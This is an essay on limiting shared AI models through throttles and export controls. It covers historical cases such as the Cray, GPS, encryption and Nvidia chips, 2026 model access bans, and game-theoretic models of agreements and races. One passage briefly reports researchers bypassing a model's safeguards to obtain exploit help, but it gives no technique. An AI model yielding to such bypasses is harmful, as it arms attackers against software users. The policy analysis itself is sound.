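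In an emergency, recipients have no time to apply for full speed. A provider could give each recipient a reserve of full-speed hours to use without asking, and review the logs afterwards. But the HAWK project took only about 60 hours, so a reserve long enough to deal with a serious intrusion could also be long enough to develop a new attack.

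## What have past limits on exported technology shown?

Governments have put limits on exported technology for decades, sometimes with exemptions much like these. Some limits were throttles, some lowered the quality of each result, and the two most recent denied users access.

| Technology | What the limit reduced | Type of limit | When it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray supercomputer in India | Processors and permitted uses | Throttle, with denial for some uses | Agreed in 1987; US security on site until 1994 |
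| Civilian GPS | Accuracy of each reading | Lower quality | 1990 to 2000 |
| Export-grade encryption | Length of the key | Lower quality | Until 2000 |
| Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips | Speed of links between chips | Throttle | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| US chip caps per country | Number of chips | Throttle | Never took effect |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Who could use the models | Denial | 12 June to 1 July 2026 |
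| GPT-5.6 | Who could use the model | Denial to all but about 20 companies | 26 June to 9 July 2026 |

### India's Cray supercomputer

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The same machine could help design nuclear weapons, and some Americans feared the technology would reach the Soviet Union. After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. In a March 1987 letter held by the National Security Archive (1987), President Reagan told Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that these safeguards were enough for the sale to go ahead.

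India wanted the XMP-24, which had two processors. In October 1987 it settled for the single-processor XMP-14, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The restriction was much like a copy cap, because a job that ran on one processor would take about as long on either machine, but the XMP-24 could run two such jobs at once.

The United States also controlled what India did with the computer. ThePrint describes high fences, armed guards and a rule that only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the room. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the United States barred the computer's use for space and nuclear research and kept it under direct American security until 1994. The rules blocked access at least once. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites Indian press reports that aeronautical engineers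 tried to use the machine for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and missiles but could not get access.

In November 1987, a month after the deal, the Indian government founded a centre called C-DAC to build India's own supercomputers. With $10 million and three years, C-DAC produced the PARAM, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. By 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as a second Cray that India had tried to buy, and it cost $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray. By then C-DAC had sold machines to universities in Canada, Britain and Germany, and nothing prevented India from using PARAMs in its nuclear programme.

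The PARAM was not a full substitute. India had replaced throughput more easily than serial speed, because the PARAM got its power from many modest processors working together and so did best on jobs that split into parts. In 1996 India's main nuclear research centre, which had built parallel computers of its own, was still planning to buy a Cray for "high-speed jobs". An engineer who had left C-DAC for Cray's parent company told Martin and Raghuram that weather programs ran badly on the PARAM. C-DAC's director disputed this, and both men worked for organisations that sold computers.

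The second Cray never left its factory in Wisconsin. American officials argued for two years over how to keep India from diverting it to weapons work, and India gave up waiting in December 1992. A Cray official complained to Auerbach that the government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran a group opposed to nuclear proliferation, thought India's need to build its own machine showed that the policy had worked. He argued that a country with a pistol is less dangerous than one with an assault rifle, and the most advanced Crays remained far more powerful than India's PARAM.

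A throttled model shared over a network would be easier to control because the provider wouldn't need guards in the recipient's country. It would also be more useful to the recipient because the provider could keep it up to date, whereas the unsold Cray used 11-year-old technology by 1993. But the same Cray official said that even a superior machine could not overcome India's anger at losing control over its use. That complaint applies more strongly to a networked model, because the provider can see every request and cut off the service from home.

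### Blurred GPS

From 1990 to 2000, the United States deliberately made GPS less accurate for civilians. The satellites broadcast slightly wrong timing signals, so an ordinary receiver could be off by about 100 metres. Military receivers had keys that let them remove the error.

Civilians got around the blurring by using a fixed receiver, whose exact location was known, to measure the current error and radio a correction to nearby receivers. This reduced errors to a few metres. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, correcting an error that another part of the government had added. The military switched the blurring off during the Gulf War of 1990–91 because it had too few military receivers and many soldiers carried civilian ones.

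Blurring the GPS signal made positions less accurate for a moving ship or missile, but for a surveyor it acted more like a limit on speed. The error drifted around the true position, so a receiver that stayed in one place for many hours could average most of it away.

President Clinton ended the deliberate blurring of civilian GPS signals on 1 May 2000, and civilian receivers around the world became roughly ten times more accurate overnight. He also announced that the United States could now deny GPS signals to particular regions when its security required it. The government had replaced a permanent limit on all civilian users with the option of cutting some off temporarily. Europe still built its own system, Galileo, partly because it didn't want to depend on satellites controlled by the American military. Galileo opened to users in 2016.

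GPS resembles a networked model in that the United States could change the accuracy limit remotely. But an AI provider can set a different limit for each country, which the United States couldn't do with GPS because the satellites broadcast to everyone and can't identify who receives the signal. Users also couldn't get around a throttle by correcting errors, as they did with GPS, because a throttle withholds tokens instead of adding errors.

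### Export-grade encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the United States generally let companies export encryption software only if the keys were short, often 40 bits, so that its intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages. Someone who tries every key has to test at most:

number of keys = 2ⁿ

An encryption key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. The export version of the Netscape web browser used 40-bit keys, while the American version used 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values. The export version scrambled messages just as quickly but protected them far less well, so the limit reduced its quality.

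People outside the American agencies could also break such keys. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape in eight days, using about 120 workstations. Foreign programmers also wrote their own strong encryption. An Australian released a free program called Fortify that restored full strength to exported copies of Netscape, which still contained the strong code but had it switched off.

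The United States also allowed exemptions. From 1997, an exported browser could use 128-bit keys when it connected to an approved bank. In January 2000, the government dropped most of the limits.

Many websites continued to support the short keys so that old browsers would work. In 2015 researchers found two ways to trick modern browsers and servers into using them. In the first attack, FREAK, breaking a website's 512-bit key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. The second, Logjam, worked against about 8% of the million most popular secure websites. The people at risk included Americans, though the export limit was not meant to affect them.

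Fortify, a free program, restored full-strength encryption in export versions of Netscape's browser. Limits on model weights sealed on a recipient's machine could be removed in a similar way, because the full-strength model is already there. A provider that keeps the model on its own servers can delete an outdated limit everywhere in a day. Limits built into chips could last much longer, as short export-grade encryption keys did, because owners keep using old hardware for years.

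### Nvidia's slowed chips

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. The rule applied only to chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions with slower links. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600 on the A100, and the H800's also ran at 400, down from 900 on the H100. Both new chips did the arithmetic for AI work almost as fast as the originals.

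Slow links matter most when many chips train a model together. The formula used earlier for waiting time gives the cost. If training on H100s spends a share g of its time on these links, the H800's slowdown is:

slowdown = 1 + (900/400 − 1) × g = 1 + 1.25 × g

If g is 20%, training takes 25% longer. Engineers can avoid much of this delay by having the chips calculate while data is in transit.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and limited how many machines each token's data could be sent to. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. V3 matched leading American models on many tests.

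DeepSeek's success shows that the United States had limited something that good engineers could partly do without. The limit may still have held the company back. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and nobody knows what it would have built with faster chips or more of them.

In October 2023 the United States dropped the test of link speed and restricted chips mainly by their arithmetic speed, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but could read its memory faster, at 4 terabytes per second. In effect, the new rule limited how many copies of a model a chip could run, but not how fast each copy ran. With the 30-billion-weight model from the earlier example, an H20 could write 67 tokens per second for each copy instead of 50, but it could run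 only about 37 copies at full speed instead of 333.

The US government required a licence for the H20 from April 2025 and allowed sales again that summer. In January 2026 it also eased its policy on the H200, a more powerful chip that Nvidia had not slowed for China. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more Chinese buyers had licences by July, but deliveries remained negligible. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing has also restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without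 explaining why.

A recipient of a networked model would have much less room to work around a limit the way DeepSeek did, because the provider controls both the software and the limit. DeepSeek had the chips in its own building and could rewrite all the software that ran on them, and Nvidia could not change a chip after selling it.

### A cap on chips per country

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that set a quota of chips for most of the world. The White House described its main terms in a fact sheet:

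| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | None |
| Most other countries | 50,000 advanced chips per country |
| Countries that sign an agreement with the United States | 100,000 |
| A trusted company based in a country that is not "of concern" | 320,000 over two years |
| Small orders, up to about 1,700 chips | Exempt, and not counted towards the country's cap |

This was a true quantity limit, since a country could buy the same chips as an ally but fewer of them. It was much looser for running models than for training them. By the earlier calculation, 50,000 H100s could run up to five million copies of a 100-billion-weight model at 50 tokens per second. In 2024, the AI company xAI had already built a single cluster with twice as many H100s, 100,000, to train its models.

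These caps never took effect. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, the week it was due to start, after complaints from the technology industry and other countries, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025). The episode is therefore evidence of how buyers and sellers react to a proposed quota, but not of whether a quota works.

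The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, in a rule that also added new limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent company. They also need one to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

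The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls says it aims to stop companies from reaching restricted chips through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). A cap on shipments alone doesn't prevent this, because companies can use chips remotely without importing them. A provider that meters its own model avoids this problem because it counts use instead of shipments.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

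On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply, and that no government order had previously used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

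Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, with a working demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had already objected that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that an administration official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

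The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, with an extra filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

This was a denial of access, and a throttle would have been a poor replacement. The government feared that someone would bypass the safeguards and get a dangerous answer, and slower copies would still have given it. A throttle on foreigners alone would also have required the nationality check that Anthropic lacked. When the model came back, Anthropic imposed its own small throttle, regardless of nationality. Until 7 July, subscribers on most paid plans could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

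### The first release of GPT-5.6

While those controls were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request.

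At launch, only about 20 companies, all approved by the government, could use GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the norm because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. The restriction limited who could use the model, but not its run speed or the number of copies.

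The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved OpenAI's release after more testing. A White House official disputed this, saying that companies decide on their own releases and need no permission. If the official is right, the limit was voluntary, though the government had just shut down a competitor's model.

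### How allies reacted

Allied governments had no warning that they would lose access to Fable 5. A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access. President Macron warned that France would not buy models from companies if "you can just flip the switch" overnight.

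They also tried to regain access. Macron discussed access through "trusted partners" with other leaders and technology executives at the G7 summit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The EU, whose cybersecurity agency had lost access, negotiated with the White House rather than Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again after the controls ended, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported. A minister from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls instead of having them imposed.

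Others argued for depending less on American models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services, and proposed measures for greater European autonomy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that the order will push more countries towards their own models or open-weight models, many of them Chinese. It cites a group of British companies planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and regional projects such as Latin America's Latam-GPT. But Latam-GPT was announced in February, four months before the order, so the cut-off can only have strengthened an existing movement.

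These two cases apply directly because the product was a model shared over a network. Remote control let the United States withdraw Fable 5 within hours and restore it in under three weeks, which it could not have done with a Cray supercomputer in New Delhi. That same power alarmed the allies. However, they were reacting to a sudden and complete loss, and might have been more tolerant of a service that ran at a tenth of the speed under terms they had agreed to in advance.

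## How would recipients, providers and rivals respond?

A government offered a throttled model can accept it, build its own or download an open one. Often it can do all three, since a ministry can use a foreign model while the country's universities train another. It has to choose when the provider wants something in return, as in Forethought's Intelsat proposal, which gives outsiders access only if they stop training frontier models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also lists shared AI resources as one way to attract countries that are not at the frontier into a safety agreement.

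### A simple model of the choice

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let θ (theta) be the amount of work the recipient may get from the model, as a share of what the provider gets from it. Extra work usually brings diminishing returns, so suppose a share θ is worth √θ, where 1 is the value of matching the provider. If the recipient refuses, it builds its own model at a cost c. It has a chance q of matching the provider, and otherwise gets nothing. It accepts the offer if:

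√θ ≥ q − c

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.1, building a model is worth 0.4 to the recipient. It therefore refuses a tenth share, which is worth 0.32, but accepts a fifth, which is worth 0.45. The smallest share it would accept is 0.4², or 16%.

That figure depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish:

| What the recipient wants | Value of a share θ | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk work | θ | 40% |
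| A mixture of tasks | √θ | 16% |
| AI research, with as many chips for experiments as the provider has | θ^0.3 | About 5% |

The last row uses Forethought's central exponent for extra copies in AI research. The model fits recipients that care about keeping up with the provider, so the first row is misleading for purely domestic work. A health service, for example, needs enough tokens to check its own prescriptions, however many the provider uses.

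It also suggests that the countries most willing to accept a tight throttle are those whose restraint is worth least to the provider. A small country with a 5% chance of success and a cost of 0.2 would lose by building a model, so it would accept any share at all. A country with an 80% chance and a cost of 0.1 would demand at least 49%.

No provider can throttle an open model, so having one available raises the share that a provider has to offer a recipient. If the best open model is worth 0.5, the provider has to offer at least a quarter share. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the lag of open models behind closed ones at more than six months, but elsewhere at only three months for certain capabilities. It expects the gap to widen, because security agencies in the leading countries will probably press developers not to release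 the most dangerous models. A recipient could also use the open model for bulk work and save its throttled allowance for the hardest problems, so even a small share of a much better model might be worth having.

### If the provider might tighten the limit

A recipient that closes its own programme has to worry about what the provider will do next. Suppose there is a chance r that the provider later cuts the share to zero, when it is too late for the recipient to start again. The recipient now accepts only if:

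(1 − r) × √θ ≥ q − c

| Chance of a later cut-off | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 28% |
| 50% | 64% |
| More than 60% | None is enough |

The recipient that accepted a fifth share would refuse it if the chance of a cut-off rose above about 11%. If it feared a tenfold reduction rather than a complete cut-off, it would tolerate a risk of up to 15%. After the sudden loss of Fable 5, few allied governments would assume there was no risk.

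A recipient can protect itself against a cut-off by keeping a small programme of its own in reserve. With a 25% risk of a cut-off, a one-fifth share alone is worth 0.34, less than the 0.4 from building its own model. If the recipient could still build after a cut-off, the offer would be worth 0.44 minus the cost of the reserve, and the recipient would accept if the reserve cost less than about 0.035. So a provider that insists that rivals close their programmes completely may have to offer a much larger share than one that tolerates small programmes.

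### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues describe a dilemma for what they call "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and money but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. If bridge powers adopt American or Chinese systems, they become dependent on a foreign provider that can restrict, degrade or end the service. The provider could also copy sensitive data, withhold its best models or demand worse terms of trade. If they avoid these systems, they become weak as the leading countries pull ahead in industry, science and war.

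Abecassis and colleagues compare four options for recipient countries. Buying access to closed models costs little at first, but it leaves a country several months behind the frontier, and its access could be cut off. Open models reduce this dependence but don't end it, partly because of licence terms such as the ban on most military uses in Meta's Llama licence. Supporting a national company is expensive, and countries that do this separately duplicate much of the same infrastructure. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that only a joint project could reach the frontier at an affordable cost while protecting its members' sovereignty.

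That conclusion is open to doubt. Their own projections are that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion and the leading training run $6.6 billion by 2028, and they cite forecasts several times higher. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this count includes people who have already moved to American companies. The project would also run on chips that American companies sell, so it would replace dependence on a model with dependence on hardware. Still, a joint project could be useful even if it failed, because in the acceptance model anything that raises q raises the share that a provider must offer.

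Forethought suggests that some countries have other means of pressure. Those that supply essential chipmaking equipment could threaten to withhold it from the United States or sell it to China. Others could threaten to close their markets to American AI or to build an "Airbus for AGI". Airbus began as a European joint venture, partly to prevent an American monopoly in airliners, and now has most of the market. Forethought concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today. The threats would be more credible if governments thought AGI was near and that they would be powerless without it.

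A provider could reduce recipients' fear of being cut off by giving up some control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways for an allied project to share a frontier model. Users could reach it directly over a network, or the project could transfer it to a licensed body in each member country, which would serve local users. A national body that holds the weights can keep the service running through a diplomatic dispute, but it can also ignore the throttle. Sealing the weights would prevent it from ignoring the throttle, but the provider could then still stop the service.

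### Why a leader might keep its side of a deal

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a bargain in which a leader shares technology and a laggard stays out of the race. In each period, two countries decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both countries. Any discovery could complete "transformative AI" and end the race, and nobody knows in advance how many discoveries will be needed.

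Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and the two go back to racing. If the deal holds, the leader is sure to arrive first, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

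The deal holds only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one worked example, each period of research lowers a country's payoff by 1 and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and one discovery in ten completes transformative AI. From then on, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The two countries cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. When the lead is only one discovery, the laggard prefers to race because it might win. When the lead is three or more, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing.

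The effect depends on the stakes. When the penalty for losing drops from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap because it has too little to fear. If early discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race whether or not the leader shares. If they bring very large benefits, no deal is possible at any gap.

Unlike this bargain, throttled access lets the recipient use the technology without learning how it works. Stafford and Trager mention that possibility only in a footnote and don't model it. The closest case they model is a leader that pays the laggard money. Such deals can collapse when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. As the leader makes discoveries, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing before the gap gets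 that wide. The leader expects this and stops paying even earlier, and so on until neither side has a reason to make the deal.

A throttled recipient that has stopped its own research could be in the same position as the laggard in the money deal. It might have an excellent service but become less able to replace that service each year. A provider could bring the arrangement closer to Stafford and Trager's bargain by also handing over older technology on a schedule. They suggest that a leader could share all its research up to a certain date. The provider might, for example, release the weights of each model once it had one two generations newer. The recipient's fallback would then improve along with the frontier, but the provider would lose control of the older models.

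Neither side would need perfect information. Stafford and Trager found cases in which the deal holds even though the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, for instance because accidents are likely or severe. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals. That deal can also work, but it may collapse through bad luck if the leader has nothing new to share when one is due.

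Their example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, so the superpowers revised the treaty to promise them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries are thought capable of building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances also protected many countries that might otherwise have built a bomb. Some of the research that Stafford and Trager cite found that civilian help made countries more likely to seek weapons. Recipients could also keep the equipment, materials and knowledge that the treaty promised, whereas countries cut off from a throttled model would keep only the work it had already done.

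### The provider's own use

A fixed cap on copies can become more restrictive as the provider's software improves. Suppose better software lets the provider triple the number of copies it runs every year, while the recipient's cap stays the same. A recipient that began with a fifth of the provider's capacity would have 6.7% of it after one year and 0.7% after three. Its share would fall below the acceptance model's 16% minimum in less than three months.

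The provider could also widen the gap on purpose by keeping its newest model for its own staff or moving more chips into its own research. It could justify either choice by citing safety or scarcity, and sometimes the justification would be valid. The provider is most tempted to do this after the recipient has closed its own programme, because the recipient can then do little about it.

One remedy is to define the cap as a fraction of the provider's use. If the recipient is entitled to a fifth of that use, every increase in it raises the recipient's allowance. This requires metering the provider's machines as well as the recipient's service. The provider would have strong reason to object, since the readings would reveal how much work it was putting into secret research. The rule would also have to cover models the provider had not yet shared, because otherwise the provider could move its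 most important work to one of those.

The two sides could also control the meter jointly, so that changing the limit required both signatures. This would stop the provider from quietly lowering the limit, but a provider that owns the building could still switch off the machines. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the Intelsat plan, describes a stronger form of joint control. Each founding country would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own chips if it thought the others were breaking the agreement. Forethought thinks the United States might accept this more readily than a switch that let any founder shut down everything. A country that destroyed its chips would also hurt itself, so the threat is believable only for a serious breach. The plan's author has since become more hesitant about an international project in general,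 partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to align AI with human intentions.

A provider could go further and accept the cap it imposes on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows why a single company would hesitate. In its model, three laboratories race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Without a limit, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three limit the share of computing power they use to make models more capable, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

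The 75% and 18 months are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a provider would have reason to prefer a cap that also bound its competitors. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan calculates that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

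### If laboratories had to serve their internal models to rivals

A 2026 proposal called internal model transparency would reduce the provider's advantage by law. Once a laboratory let its own staff use a new model, it would also have to let researchers at competing laboratories use it.

Sharing models is meant to weaken the incentive to automate AI research. A laboratory with the best coding model can use it to improve its models for science, medicine and other fields, and so overtake rivals that were ahead in them. Companies already guard this advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI's staff used its coding tool in the period before GPT-5's launch. If everyone could use the best coding model, a laboratory would gain less from building it first. It might let a competitor pay for that work and spend its own money on better scientific data. Outsiders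 could also test internal models for dangerous behaviour before a public release.

Throttling would be an easy way to dodge this duty. Suppose a laboratory had 3.7 million copies working on its own research at 60 tokens per second, and offered a rival 1,000 copies at 5 tokens per second. It would be sharing the full model, but by Forethought's formula for AI research, the rival's copies would make progress about 41 times more slowly than the laboratory's own, even if both had the same number of chips for experiments. The laboratory could get a similar result by charging an absurdly high price or quietly serving a weaker version.

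A regulator could require the same speed and the same price for insiders and outsiders. Requiring the same number of copies would be harder. A laboratory with three rivals would have to give up three-quarters of its research capacity to provide each of them with as many copies as it kept. Rivals could supply their own chips, but then the owner would have to send its weights to a competitor's building. A workable rule would therefore have to allow some throttling, and the regulator would have to determine whether a claimed chip shortage was real.

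Gan's model offers some support for the idea behind the proposal. In the model, if every laboratory published its findings about capabilities at once, none could get ahead, each would bear the full danger its research added, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Internal model transparency is a weaker measure because it shares the finished model rather than the findings, and a tight throttle would restore most of the head start. The proposal could also help lagging companies compete again. Gan finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more laboratories, so the proposal might speed up AI development before slowing it down.

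### Would sharing calm a race or speed up the laggards?

Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI could intensify competition and make development less safe. The size of this effect depends on where the follower's progress comes from. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Gan assumes that the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely, which implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. Nobody has measured this share directly.

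Gan's simpler formula shows what a shared model might do. If the follower's own research moves at a steady speed a, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap G each month, the follower catches a stationary leader in:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, δ is about 0.13 and δG/a is about 3.9. If access to the leader's model doubled the speed of the follower's own research, the catch-up time would fall to 8.2 months. If the follower instead used the model for distillation, and this made diffusion 50% faster, the catch-up time would fall to 9.7 months. A tighter throttle would reduce the research speedup more than the diffusion speedup, because even modest quotas allow a lot of distillation.

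However, sharing gives the follower a reason to keep an agreement. Gan considers a pause in which two countries stop improving their models and watch each other for secret advances. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a follower started cheating, the faster it could catch up. It would take 12 months if it started at the beginning, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. Both sides can sustain the deal as long as the leader would have at least 6.9 months to respond, which in Gan's example is true until month 18.9.

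Suppose the follower in this example also gets access to a throttled model as a reward. On Gan's scale, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0. Suppose access adds 0.2 to the follower's payoff, takes nothing from the leader's, and continues until the leader catches the follower cheating. By Gan's formula, the leader would then need only 6.2 months to respond, and the deal would last until about month 22. But if access also cut the follower's catch-up time by more than about a tenth, the deal would end sooner than without sharing. These payoffs are invented, as Gan says the original ones are, but the narrow margin suggests that a provider should look closely at which tasks it allows. Help with hospitals or tax offices, for example, could increase the reward without doing much for a secret AI programme.

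### Reassurance or domination?

A rival outside the arrangement might see it very differently from a recipient. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would try to disable another's project to build AI that could dominate it, first by spying and hacking and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. The idea rests mainly on the nuclear analogy, and no government has yet had to decide whether to carry out such a threat.

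In this account, the provider's own use of its models alarms rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, they could fit a decade of AI development into a year. A cap on foreign customers would not slow these copies. A rival might conclude that the provider was arming itself while making other countries dependent on it, and might see the throttle as proof that the provider meant to stay ahead.

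The effect also depends on how much a small lead matters. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models countries that can gain speed by neglecting safety, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage makes victory much more likely. In such a race, a provider that shared its model but kept a modest lead would offer little reassurance. Sharing would also let rivals see how good the model was. According to the journal version (2024), a country that overestimates its rival may neglect safety to keep up, whereas one that learns it is far behind may give up. Access to the model could correct an overestimate, but only if the rival believed that the provider was not holding back a much better one.

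*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement by how much a country would improve its chance of winning the race by being the first to break it. By this test, throttled sharing gives recipients a stronger reason to comply than it gives providers. A recipient that secretly resumed training would lose the shared model when the provider found out, and would still be behind. A provider that cut off a recipient with no programme of its own would keep its whole lead and have one fewer competitor.

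Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency, inspections and joint off-switches to keep the standoff stable, and they want countries to be able to tell a threatening project from ordinary AI services. A meter that covered the provider's own use could help. If it showed that most of the chips were serving hospitals and businesses abroad, a rival would have less reason to attack them, and an attack would also anger every country that relied on the service. The meter would also give the rival early warning if millions of copies suddenly switched to AI research. A provider that expected to make such a switch would be unlikely to agree to the meter.
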